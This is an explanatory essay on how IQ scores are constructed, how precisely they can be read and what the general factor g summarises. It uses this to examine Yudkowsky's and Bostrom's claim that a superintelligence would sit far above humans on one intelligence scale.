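# Comparing intelligence across minds: what IQ scores measure and whether a much higher intelligence would differ in kind

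## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems. People compare the intelligence of one person with that of another, of an ape and, lately, of a computer program. A person's IQ is a test score that gives their rank among people of the same age, but there is no score for apes or programs that everyone accepts. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still often say that a future machine could be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, or further, and that a gap of that size would make it a different kind of mind.

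### The line from the mouse to Einstein and beyond

The modern form of this claim goes back to a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He first drew intelligence as he thought everyday life presents it, as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two side by side. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with at most small genetic differences, while a chimpanzee differs far more in design from either of them. Toward the right end he put minds from science fiction, such as a brain the size of a planet, and he admitted that this was arguing from fiction.

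As Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggesting that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described AI advancing along this scale. AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but "a few moments later" it has passed the physicist Ed Witten.

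The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, because he had grown up with the idea of planet-sized brains and Hofstadter had not. Another possible explanation is that the line has no units. Two people can agree on the order of the names but space them very differently, and the drawing gives them no way to tell who is right.

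It helps to take the drawing apart. Someone who accepts all of it has accepted four things:

1. Minds can be put in order, from less to more intelligent.
2. The distances between them mean something.
3. The human range is narrow compared with the rest of the line.
4. A mind far enough above ours would differ from it in kind.

A person can hold some of these and reject others, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

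In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the idea that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, by intelligence. They point out that anyone who predicts exponential growth in machine intelligence assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be plotted on a graph. Yet they quote Bostrom, who grants that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat people at arithmetic. Ranking bats below humans therefore requires deciding how much sonar counts relative to other abilities.

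Even if the order is right, we can't get the distances from it, just as we can't tell from the finishing order of a race whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. The line could also be measuring several things. Early in his talk, Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols. He says the two have basically the same brain, because the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor are too few for complicated new machinery to evolve. On that view Kanzi and Witten are close in brain design, though far apart in what their species have made (broken-off branches compared with intercontinental missiles). A few minutes later, Bostrom puts the chimpanzee a long way below the village idiot, and there the distance is years of engineering work. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks brain design is what separates the chimpanzee from the village idiot. All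 of these distances might be real, but they are distances in different things, so we learn little about the others by getting the spacing right for one.

The claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range is mostly inferred from anatomy. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts describes and rejects the argument that because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical, human intelligence must cover a tiny part of the possible range, and AI will therefore cross it very quickly. Similar structure does not imply similar performance. A car with a cut fuel line is nearly identical to a working car, but it can't be driven. Finding out whether people's abilities are close together requires measuring them, which researchers have done.

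The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the work they can do. Only quality superintelligence looks, on its face, like a different kind of mind. A line is a poor way to show this difference, because moving right along it only means having more of whatever it measures. The claim that something new appears at some point on the line needs a separate argument.

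It is also unclear how far the line extends. Bostrom argues that it extends far to the right because computer hardware has fewer limits than brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times, and a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain must fit in a skull. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, guessed that problems may get exponentially harder until no mind can make progress, and that this might also be why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

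### Where the IQ score came from

The drawing has no units, so people use IQ points when they want to put a number on a gap between minds. IQ tests began in 1905, when the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks, ranging from very easy to hard, to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. In a later version they sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, so an examiner could say that a child performed like a typical seven-year-old. Binet denied that the tasks measured intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

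Lewis Terman of Stanford University published an American version in 1916 and expressed the result as a quotient, the child's mental age divided by the actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old gets 10/8 × 100 = 125. The formula doesn't work for adults, because performance stops rising with age. A forty-year-old who does as well as a typical twenty-year-old would score 50, even if most forty-year-olds do equally well.

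David Wechsler dropped the division of mental age by actual age in his 1939 test for adults. He compared each person's score with those of others the same age and reported how far it was above or below their average, which he set at 100. The name "intelligence quotient" survived, although the score was no longer a quotient. An IQ of 125, which once meant a mental age a quarter above one's actual age, now means a score in about the top 5 percent of one's age group.

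The content of the tests has changed as well. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all the major IQ tests of the past three decades follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This theory arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

### Four statistical ideas

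**Standard deviation** measures how spread out a set of scores is. If five people take a test and get 21, 27, 30, 33 and 39 questions right, the mean is 30, and their distances from it are 9, 3, 0, 3 and 9. The squares of these distances average 180/5 = 36, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 6. The highest score is 9/6 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On the IQ scale, where the mean is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, the equivalent score would be 122.5.

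**The normal curve** is bell-shaped, with most people near the middle and fewer and fewer toward the ends. IQ scores follow it closely, partly because test makers scale them to fit it. On this curve, about 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, about 1 in 44 above 130, and about 1 in 740 above 145.

**A percentile** is the percentage of people who score below a given score. An IQ of 100 is at the 50th percentile, 115 at the 84th, 130 at the 98th and 145 at about the 99.9th. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person past 34% of people, while going from 130 to 145 moves them past only about 2%, though both steps are 15 points. We can't tell from the points or percentiles alone which step is the bigger difference in ability.

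**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other along a straight line. It is calculated by expressing each person's standing on each test in standard deviations, multiplying the two standings, and averaging the products. If the same five people take a second test and get the same five scores, except that the two lowest scorers swap places and so do the two highest, the correlation is 0.6. In a large group, a correlation of 0.6 means that people two standard deviations above the mean on one test average 1.2 above it on the other. In IQ points, people who score 130 on the first test would average 118 on the second, though some would score much higher and some lower.

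### What the word "intelligence" covers

This arithmetic works on any scores. Whether they measure intelligence depends on what the word means, and in 2007 the AI researchers Legg and Hutter gathered some seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. The test makers also disagreed. Binet thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or good sense. Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Wechsler defined it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings.

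Three definitions from the collection are enough for most purposes. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as only what intelligence tests measure. Walter Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. Legg and Hutter's own definition is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Among people, these may give similar rankings, so the choice between them hardly matters. With very different minds, the choice can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose a chess program and a ten-year-old who learned the rules last month each try a hundred chess puzzles. The program solves all of them and the child solves twenty, so the program wins on test performance. But the program needed ten million practice games to get there, while the child has played only thirty. After its own first thirty games, the program could solve only five puzzles,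 so the child wins on learning from experience. The child would also be far better at finding the way to city hall, and so wins by a lot on achieving goals in many environments.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the learning definition more exact by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. On this view, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since unlimited practice can produce it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games that come without instructions, puts part of this idea into practice. For each level an AI system completes, the scorers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system took, then square the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores (10/100)² = 1 percent. Without the squaring it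 would score 10 percent, so the choice of formula changes the system's score tenfold, though the human is ahead either way.

How an AI agent compares with humans on these games also depends on how the comparison is worded. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which an agent cleared 143 of 183 levels. On 66 percent of the levels it cleared, it was at least as economical as the human baseline. The agent therefore learned at least as efficiently as a good human player on most of the levels it cleared, but it failed to clear the other 40. The count also starts when the game does, so it excludes whatever the underlying model learned in training and whatever the human learned in childhood.

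Whole verdicts can also change with the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human-style test batteries and on efficiency of learning, and it could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and the systems have changed since, so the individual verdicts should not be given much weight. The differences among them are harder to dismiss, because the evidence was the same each time.

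### The order of the checks

A claim that one mind is far more intelligent than another raises several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first are how test makers produce an IQ score and how large a difference between two people's scores must be before it is more than measurement error. The next are what the single number summarises and what a gap in it predicts about the two people.

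If IQ scores hold up that far, the next question is whether a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. It may not, in which case the distance between people has to be measured on tasks with a true zero, such as problems solved per hour. Those tasks also provide evidence for or against the claim that the human range is narrow.

So far the comparison has been among people living at the same time. Extending it to earlier generations, apes or machines requires a test that measures the same thing in all of them, and Yudkowsky's drawing also requires that all minds fit on one line. Difference in kind comes last because the phrase has several senses, some of which can be true of two minds even if no such line exists.

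## How an IQ score is made and how precisely it can be read

An IQ test gives points for right answers, and the total is converted into a score that indicates how many people of the same age did worse. How far we can trust a score of 145, or a ten-point gap between two people, depends on how that conversion is done.

### From answers to a score

Pearson published the fifth and current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, in 2024 for people aged 16 to 90. It has 20 subtests, but an examiner can work out the overall IQ from only seven of them, in about 45 minutes. A subtest might involve explaining what words mean or finding the missing piece of a pattern.

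A raw score, the number of points a person earns on a subtest, means little until we compare it with other people's scores. Forty points is a good result if most people get thirty, but not if most get fifty. The comparison group is called the norm sample, and for the WAIS-5 it had 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). Pearson collected their results in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables.

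An IQ compares a person with others of the same age, so one raw score can produce quite different IQs. Many of the same Scots took the Moray House Test, an old school test with a maximum of 76 points, at age 11 and again in old age. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages for two groups of them, the Lothian Birth Cohorts of 1921 and 1936. At age 11, the 1936 group averaged 49.3 points with a standard deviation of 11.3. If we treat them as a norm sample, a child with 65 points was (65 − 49.3)/11.3 = 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 121. The same 65 points give an IQ of 101 when compared with that group at age 70, and 114 when compared with the 1921 group at age 90.

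A person's IQ can therefore stay the same while their performance changes a lot. Members of the 1921 cohort who kept returning for testing averaged 63.4 points at age 79 and 51.9 at age 90. Someone who matched the average at both ages would have had an IQ of 100 each time.

On Wechsler tests the examiner first converts each raw score into a subtest score from 1 to 19, where 10 is average for the age and 3 points are one standard deviation. The examiner then adds up the subtest scores and looks up the IQ for that sum in another table. Someone who scores equally far above average on every subtest gets an IQ that is even further above average, because few people do that well on all the subtests. Suppose the seven subtests all correlate at 0.5 with one another. Their sum then has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of √(7 × 9 + 42 × 0.5 × 9) ≈ 15.9, since each subtest contributes its own variance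 of 9 and each of the 42 ordered pairs contributes 0.5 × 9. A person who gets 13 on every subtest is one standard deviation above average on each, at the 84th percentile. But the sum of 91 is 1.32 standard deviations above average, which makes an IQ of 120, at the 91st percentile.

By the same arithmetic, the top mark of 19 on all seven subtests adds up to 133, which is 3.97 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of almost exactly 160. The standard Wechsler tables have traditionally stopped at 160.

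### Quotients and ranks

Terman's quotient did not depend on a child's rank among children of the same age. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old scored 150, however many other six-year-olds could do the same. How rare that score is depends on how widely mental ages vary among children of the same age, and the formula does not ensure that this spread grows in proportion to age.

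In an invented example, mental ages have a standard deviation of 1 year among six-year-olds and 1.5 years among twelve-year-olds. A six-year-old with a quotient of 150 is three years ahead, which is three standard deviations, or about 1 child in 740. A twelve-year-old with the same quotient is six years ahead, which is four standard deviations, or about 1 in 31,600. The same IQ is therefore more than forty times as rare at twelve as at six.

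Scoring by rank fixes this. Test makers find what share of an age group falls below a given result and assign the IQ that has the same share below it on the normal curve, so the 98th percentile becomes about 130 at every age. Silverman (2009), in *The Measurement of Giftedness*, recounts that the Stanford–Binet, the American test that grew out of Terman's, replaced the quotient with tables in 1960. But it kept a standard deviation of 16 until its fifth edition in 2003, so a 148 on the older editions marks the same rank as a 145 on a Wechsler test. Interpreting a child's reported IQ of 180 therefore requires knowing which test it came from and whether it is a rank or a quotient.

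### Measurement error

A person who took two equivalent tests would probably get slightly different scores, because of a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep or a list of words that happened to suit them. Test theorists treat each observed score as the sum of a true score, which is the average the person would get over many equivalent tests, and an error, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. "True" is a technical term here, and a true score may not reflect what the test is meant to measure, because a test can measure the wrong thing very consistently.

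Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Variation here means the square of the standard deviation, which for IQ is 15² = 225. If reliability is 0.95, a fair figure for a full-length IQ test, the other 5 percent is error. That is 11.25, and its square root is 3.35. In general:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

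So the typical error is about 3.4 points when reliability is 0.95.

Someone who scores 145 on an IQ test probably has a true score below 145. That score might come from a person with a true score of 140 who had 5 points of good luck, or from a person with a true score of 150 who had 5 points of bad luck. Good and bad luck of that size are equally common, but on the normal curve there are about eight people with a true score of 140 for every one with 150. Most of the 145s that arise in these two ways therefore belong to people who had good luck.

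The best estimate allows for this by multiplying the score's distance from the mean by the test's reliability: 100 + 0.95 × 45 = 142.75, or about 143. The standard error of that estimate is 15 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 3.27 points, so the 95 percent range, 1.96 standard errors either side, is about 136 to 149. The observed score of 145 is about 2 points above the middle of that range.

This is regression to the mean. If a school tests a thousand children, picks those who scored 145 and tests them again the next week with an equivalent test, they will average about 143 even if nothing about them has changed. Children who scored 55 will average about 57.

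### How far apart two people must be

Comparing two people brings in two errors, one for each score. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the standard error of the difference is 3.35 × √2 = 4.74 points, and a gap has to exceed 1.96 times this, about 9 points, before we can rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. The threshold rises quickly as tests get less reliable:

| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Smallest gap that passes at 95% |
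|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.95 | 3.4 points | 9.3 points |
| 0.90 | 4.7 points | 13.1 points |
| 0.80 | 6.7 points | 18.6 points |

A smaller gap is still some evidence. If one person scores 125 and another 120 on a test with a reliability of 0.95, the chance that the first has the higher true score is about 85 percent. That may be enough when little is at stake, but a school that admits the first child and turns away the second will choose the child with the lower true score about one time in seven. A gap of 30 points is far too large for measurement error to explain, so such error is seldom the problem with a claim that one person is much more intelligent than another.

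### The same person years later

All of this concerns two people tested at about the same time, but people's rankings also change over the years. In *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) pooled 205 samples totaling 87,408 people who took tests at least twice. For general intelligence, the average correlation between a test at age 20 and one five years later was 0.80. People who score 130 at age 20 would therefore average 124 at 25, and about 95 percent of them would score between 106 and 142.

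Measurement error again explains some of that movement. Among the studies of general intelligence with known reliability, correcting for this error raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.89. That is still below 1, so some of the movement is real, though most people stay fairly close to where they were.

Young children's scores are much less stable. Breit and colleagues estimate how long a score stays stable enough to justify a decision about an individual. They require a correlation of at least 0.80 between the earlier and later scores, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, an eight-year-old's score is usable for almost two years, a twelve-year-old's for about four, and an adult's for about six. No score from before age six meets the cut-off. These are averages for healthy people, mostly in rich Western countries, and an illness or a change of school can shift one child's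 score much faster.

The Lothian cohorts extend the interval to most of a lifetime. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 in both cohorts between scores on the Moray House Test at ages 11 and 79. *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years* follows 106 members of the 1921 cohort for another eleven years and reports a correlation of 0.54 between scores at 11 and 90. The people who came back at 90 differed less from one another than the whole population does, which lowers the correlation. Correcting for this range restriction raises it to 0.67. At these correlations, people who had an IQ of 130 at 11 would average between 116 and 120 at 90. That is a lot of stability for one school test across 79 years, but a childhood score is not a reliable substitute for testing the same person in old age.

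### Practice and effort

Practice tends to raise scores, unlike measurement error, which is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite an earlier analysis of 75 samples in which people gained 0.24 standard deviations the second time they took a test of cognitive ability. That is 3.6 IQ points, a little more than the standard error in the example above. The gain was larger when people took the identical test again or had coaching in between. It fades slowly, and Breit and colleagues mention studies that detected it after seven years or more. The norm sample took the test without such practice, so a person's second score slightly overstates how they compare with that sample.

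PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Timothy Bates in which people offered money to do better reported trying harder on a second test of spatial reasoning, but scored no higher than they otherwise would have. The result counts against the idea that ordinary differences in motivation explain much of the difference in scores. It is less informative about whether to trust a low score from a bored teenager who ticks boxes at random, since adults who volunteer for an experiment are presumably making some effort already.

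### The same person on a different test

The standard error of measurement describes how much a person's score would vary across equivalent tests. Two people have often taken different tests, with different tasks, time limits and norm samples, which makes comparing their scores less certain. Research on this is limited, but a typical figure comes from *Playing Analog Games Is Associated With Reduced Declines in Cognitive Function*, another study of the 1936 Lothian cohort, which puts the correlation between the Moray House Test and a revision of the Stanford–Binet at about 0.8 among eleven-year-olds.

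When two tests correlate at 0.8, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 9.5 points, and about one person in nine gets two IQs that are 15 or more points apart. If the tests measured exactly the same thing with a reliability of 0.95, about one person in 600 would. To compare two people who took different tests, we should treat the correlation between the tests as if it were the reliability. The last row of the table then applies, and the gap between their scores has to be about 19 points instead of 9.

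The meta-analysis by Breit and colleagues similarly found that, for general intelligence, the correlation over time was about 0.10 lower when researchers used a different test on the second occasion.

IQ tests can disagree widely on very high scores. Silverman, a psychologist who specialises in gifted children, reports on 20 children who took both a version of the Stanford–Binet with norms from 1972 and the third edition of Wechsler's test for children, published in 1991. They averaged 173 on the first and 134 on the second, and one child's scores differed by 60 points.

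Regression to the mean explains part of this difference, if these children came to attention because of their scores on the older test. With a correlation of 0.8, we would expect a group that averages 173 on one test to average about 158 on another, which leaves 24 points unexplained. The older test had a higher ceiling and let examiners use the quotient for scores beyond its tables. Its norms were also out of date, which raised scores because average performance had risen over the generations. Silverman attributes much of the difference to speed. On the Wechsler test of 1991, a twelve-year-old who solved every block puzzle correctly, but too slowly for any bonus points, got at most 9 on that subtest, which is below average. The children averaged 141 on the verbal half of that test, where nearly everything was untimed, and 120 on the other half, where speed affected scores.

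The scores of 173 and 134 measure somewhat different things about the same children, so neither is simply a mistake. The phrase "the child's IQ" doesn't specify which measure is meant.

### Why very high scores are weak evidence

An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 31,600 scores that high. The WAIS-5 norm sample has 2,020 people, so the expected number at or above 160 is 2,020/31,600 = 0.06, and the odds are about fifteen to one that the sample contains nobody at that level. Even at 145, we would expect fewer than three people, spread over an age range of 75 years. If the publisher divided the sample into ten equal age groups, a typical group would have four or five people above 130 and none above 145.

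The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet had a larger norm sample of 4,800 people, and the highest score among them was 148, according to Silverman. Yet its ordinary tables go up to 160 and its extended table to 225. The test makers extrapolated the scores above 148, continuing the pattern they had found among people with less extreme scores. The pattern may well continue for a while above 148, but nobody in the sample scored high enough to confirm it.

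The normal curve also may not describe the far end correctly. In the 1920s Terman found many more children above 170 than it predicted, though his scores were quotients, which need not follow the curve. The claim that only one person in 31,600 would score 160 or higher is therefore calculated from the curve rather than based on a count of people.

Measurement error is also a bigger problem for very high scores. With a reliability of 0.95, a person who scores 160 has an estimated true score of 157, and the chance that their true score is 160 or more is a little under one in five. Even this overstates the test's precision, because it assumes that the error is the same size everywhere on the scale. Near the ceiling, only a few questions are hard enough to tell people apart, and one or two of them can decide between 150 and 160. If someone answers every question correctly, the test was too easy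 to measure how able they are.

Very high IQ scores correspond to ranks too rare for the human population to fill. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1 person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive. If we could rank all of them without error, ignoring age, the top person would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be about 1 in 10⁴⁰, but only around 10¹¹ humans have ever lived.

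A mind that outperformed every living person would therefore score "above 195" by rank, and the scale could not show how far above. The quotient allows a score of 300, but only for a child, such as a six-year-old who performs like a typical eighteen-year-old.

### The case for extended scores

People who work with very gifted children complain that a test that stops at 145 or 160 gives the same score to children who may need quite different schooling. Silverman makes this case, and parts of it are hard to dispute. Some children earn 13 or more raw points beyond what they need for the top mark of 19 on a Wechsler vocabulary subtest, but the extra points don't raise their mark.

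Tests meant for older students reveal differences in ability between children who score equally well on a test that is too easy for them. In the American talent searches, twelve- and thirteen-year-olds who do very well on tests for their own grade take a college entrance exam designed for students about to leave school. Two children who both reached the 97th percentile in mathematics for their grade can score anywhere from 200, the lowest possible score, to 800, the highest, on the mathematics part of the exam.

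Silverman therefore favours going back to quotients for such children, or extending the norm tables upward. One boy had a quotient of 199 at seven and 203 when retested, and at fourteen he got perfect marks on both the verbal and mathematical parts of a preliminary college entrance exam. Publishers have partly accepted the idea. In 2008 Pearson issued extended tables for the fourth edition of Wechsler's children's test, with top scores between 180 and 210 for children under ten.

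The test makers' reply dates from the 1980s, when the fourth edition of the Stanford–Binet was due to have a maximum score of 148. Silverman telephoned the three people constructing it, and each explained that the norm sample had too few highly gifted children to support higher scores. One of them, Elizabeth Hagen, added that a test has to cover a whole age group in a reasonable time. She had tried some problems that only children in classes for the gifted could solve, and left them out because they were useless for nearly everyone else.

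On this reply, children above the ceiling may differ, but the test makers couldn't say by how much, or how rare each child was. The talent searches are consistent with this, because they show that one child is ahead of another and roughly what work each is ready for, without giving either an IQ. A quotient can provide similar information. The boy who scored 199 at seven did about as well on that test as a typical fourteen-year-old, which is useful for his teachers to know.

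Treating a quotient as an ordinary, rank-based IQ is misleading. The highest score in the records of Silverman's centre is over 262, and a rank-based IQ that high would be far too rare to expect even one among everyone who has ever lived. The publisher of the Stanford–Binet still allowed examiners to use the old version as a supplement, provided they acknowledged that its scores were on a different scale from rank-based IQs. Because the scales differ, the gap between a quotient of 262 and a rank-based IQ of 145 isn't meaningful.

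## What the single score summarises

An IQ score combines results on tasks that have little obvious in common, such as explaining words and completing patterns. A single number makes sense only if people who do well on some of the tasks tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that they do. He found that schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics and mathematics correlated positively with how well the children could tell musical pitches apart.

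Psychologists have repeatedly found positive correlations between scores on different tests of mental ability, a pattern they call the positive manifold. We might have expected children who are good with words to be worse at sums, since an hour spent learning one is an hour not spent on the other. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is a fierce critic of what psychologists have made of the positive manifold, but in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) he accepts that almost any set of mental ability tests will show it.

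### Two models with the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was that every test measures a general factor, which he called g, plus something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a pattern test 0.7 and an arithmetic test 0.6. If the tests share only g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and patterns correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for, here 64, 49 and 36 percent.

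Godfrey Thomson, who developed the Moray House tests that the Lothian cohorts took, showed that the same correlations could arise without a general factor. For example, the mind might have 10,000 small processes, with skill at one unrelated to skill at any other. A person's score on a test would be the sum of how well they do on the processes it uses. The vocabulary test might use a random 64 percent of the processes, the pattern test a random 49 percent and the arithmetic test a random 36 percent.

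The vocabulary test then uses 6,400 of the 10,000 processes and the pattern test uses 4,900. By chance, they share about 10,000 × 0.64 × 0.49 = 3,136. Someone who happens to be good at those will tend to do well on both tests. Dividing the number of shared processes by √(6,400 × 4,900) = 5,600 gives the correlation, which is again 0.56. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the proportions of processes that the two tests use.

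| Pair of tests | Spearman's model | Thomson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and patterns | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Patterns and arithmetic | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

About 1,129 processes happen to serve all three tests, and a defender of Spearman could call those the common cause. This defence becomes weaker as the number of tests grows. Shalizi simulated eleven tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which served all eleven. A single factor still accounted for 48 percent of the variation in the scores.

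Checking Spearman's model takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. If we add a spelling test with a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs should give the same answer each time. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman relied on this check, and his own data nearly passed it. But Thomson's model also gives equal products if the spelling test draws on 25 percent of the processes, so we could not tell from the correlations alone which model had produced them.

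### Broad and narrow abilities

In larger and more varied sets of tests, the check fails. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 on g should correlate at 0.49, but if both involve words, the correlation might be 0.65 because they share something besides g. Shalizi considers Spearman's original theory refuted for this reason, and concedes that the simple version of Thomson's model has the same problem. His simulated scores easily passed a statistical test for a single factor that real batteries such as Wechsler's fail.

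Psychologists responded by adding levels. They first group tests that correlate unusually strongly with one another, and treat what each group has in common as a broad ability, such as verbal ability or memory. The broad abilities also correlate positively with one another, so repeating the analysis on them yields g at the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy comes from this method. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* describes a recent version with 16 broad abilities between g and the narrow skills.

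Some broad abilities correlate much more strongly with g than others. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) reports that, in one test battery, numerical reasoning had a loading of 0.98 on g and memory only 0.50. So g accounted for 96 percent of the differences between people in numerical reasoning, but only 25 percent of those in memory. A single score would be a much better guide to these people's numerical reasoning than to their memory.

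The usual figure for g's share of the variation across a battery is 40 to 60 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives this range for the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) warns that this method overstates g, because it does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the three-test example, g accounts for 50 percent of the variation on average, but the first principal component captures 66 percent.

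An IQ score reflects g better than any one subtest does, because the specific parts partly cancel when we add the subtests up. The seven subtests from the last section all correlated at 0.5, so each has a loading of √0.5 = 0.71. This means g accounts for half the variation in each subtest, but 87.5 percent of the variation in their total.

The total can still leave out a lot about one person. Someone whose g is two standard deviations above average would be expected to score 1.4 standard deviations above average on each of those subtests, but their actual scores would vary considerably. About one such person in seven would score below average on at least one subtest, partly because of measurement error and partly because they really are worse at that task.

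### Whether g depends on the tests

If a different set of tests produced a different g, the ranking of people would depend on a publisher's choice of tasks. Johnson and colleagues checked this with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart and the twins' relatives. They took three batteries by different designers, with 42 tests in all. One battery included anagrams and proverbs, another had people follow family trees and mentally rotate objects, and the third was Wechsler's test for adults. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery, and the three correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

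*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeats the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had few verbal tasks and many tests of perception and dexterity. The correlations between the g factors from different batteries were at least 0.95, except for those involving a short test with four similar pattern tasks. The lowest of those was 0.77. So g is much the same whichever large and varied battery it comes from, though a small and narrow one can miss part of it.

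This is good evidence that g does not depend on which tests are chosen, but weaker evidence that it is a single capacity. Johnson and colleagues point out that some earlier near-perfect correlations, between versions of g extracted from the same tests by different methods, followed from a 1938 theorem. Under that theorem, any two positively weighted sums of the same many variables will correlate at close to 1 if the variables all correlate positively. Their own comparison, across different tests, is a stricter check, but Thomson's model would also pass it, since two large batteries that draw at random on the same pool of processes would produce the same general factor.

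### Where the correlations could come from

The oldest account is that g is a real capacity people have in different amounts, perhaps a property of the brain such as the speed or efficiency of its neurons. Besides the agreement between batteries, the best evidence for this account comes from *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, which reports that g tends to be the part of test performance most closely associated with life outcomes, brain-imaging measures and genetic variants. The same review calls the cause of the correlations between tests a mystery. Similarly, the main objection in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* is that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what g is, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

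Heritability doesn't settle the question, although people often cite it. If each of Thomson's many processes is partly heritable, their sum will be too, and so will any g calculated from test scores.

**Mutualism**, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who knows more words can follow an explanation of a puzzle, and a child who reasons well can work out a new word's meaning from context. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning are uncorrelated and vary equally in a group of small children. If each child's standing on each ability then shifts by a fifth of their initial standing on the other, the correlation rises to 0.38 without any general capacity.

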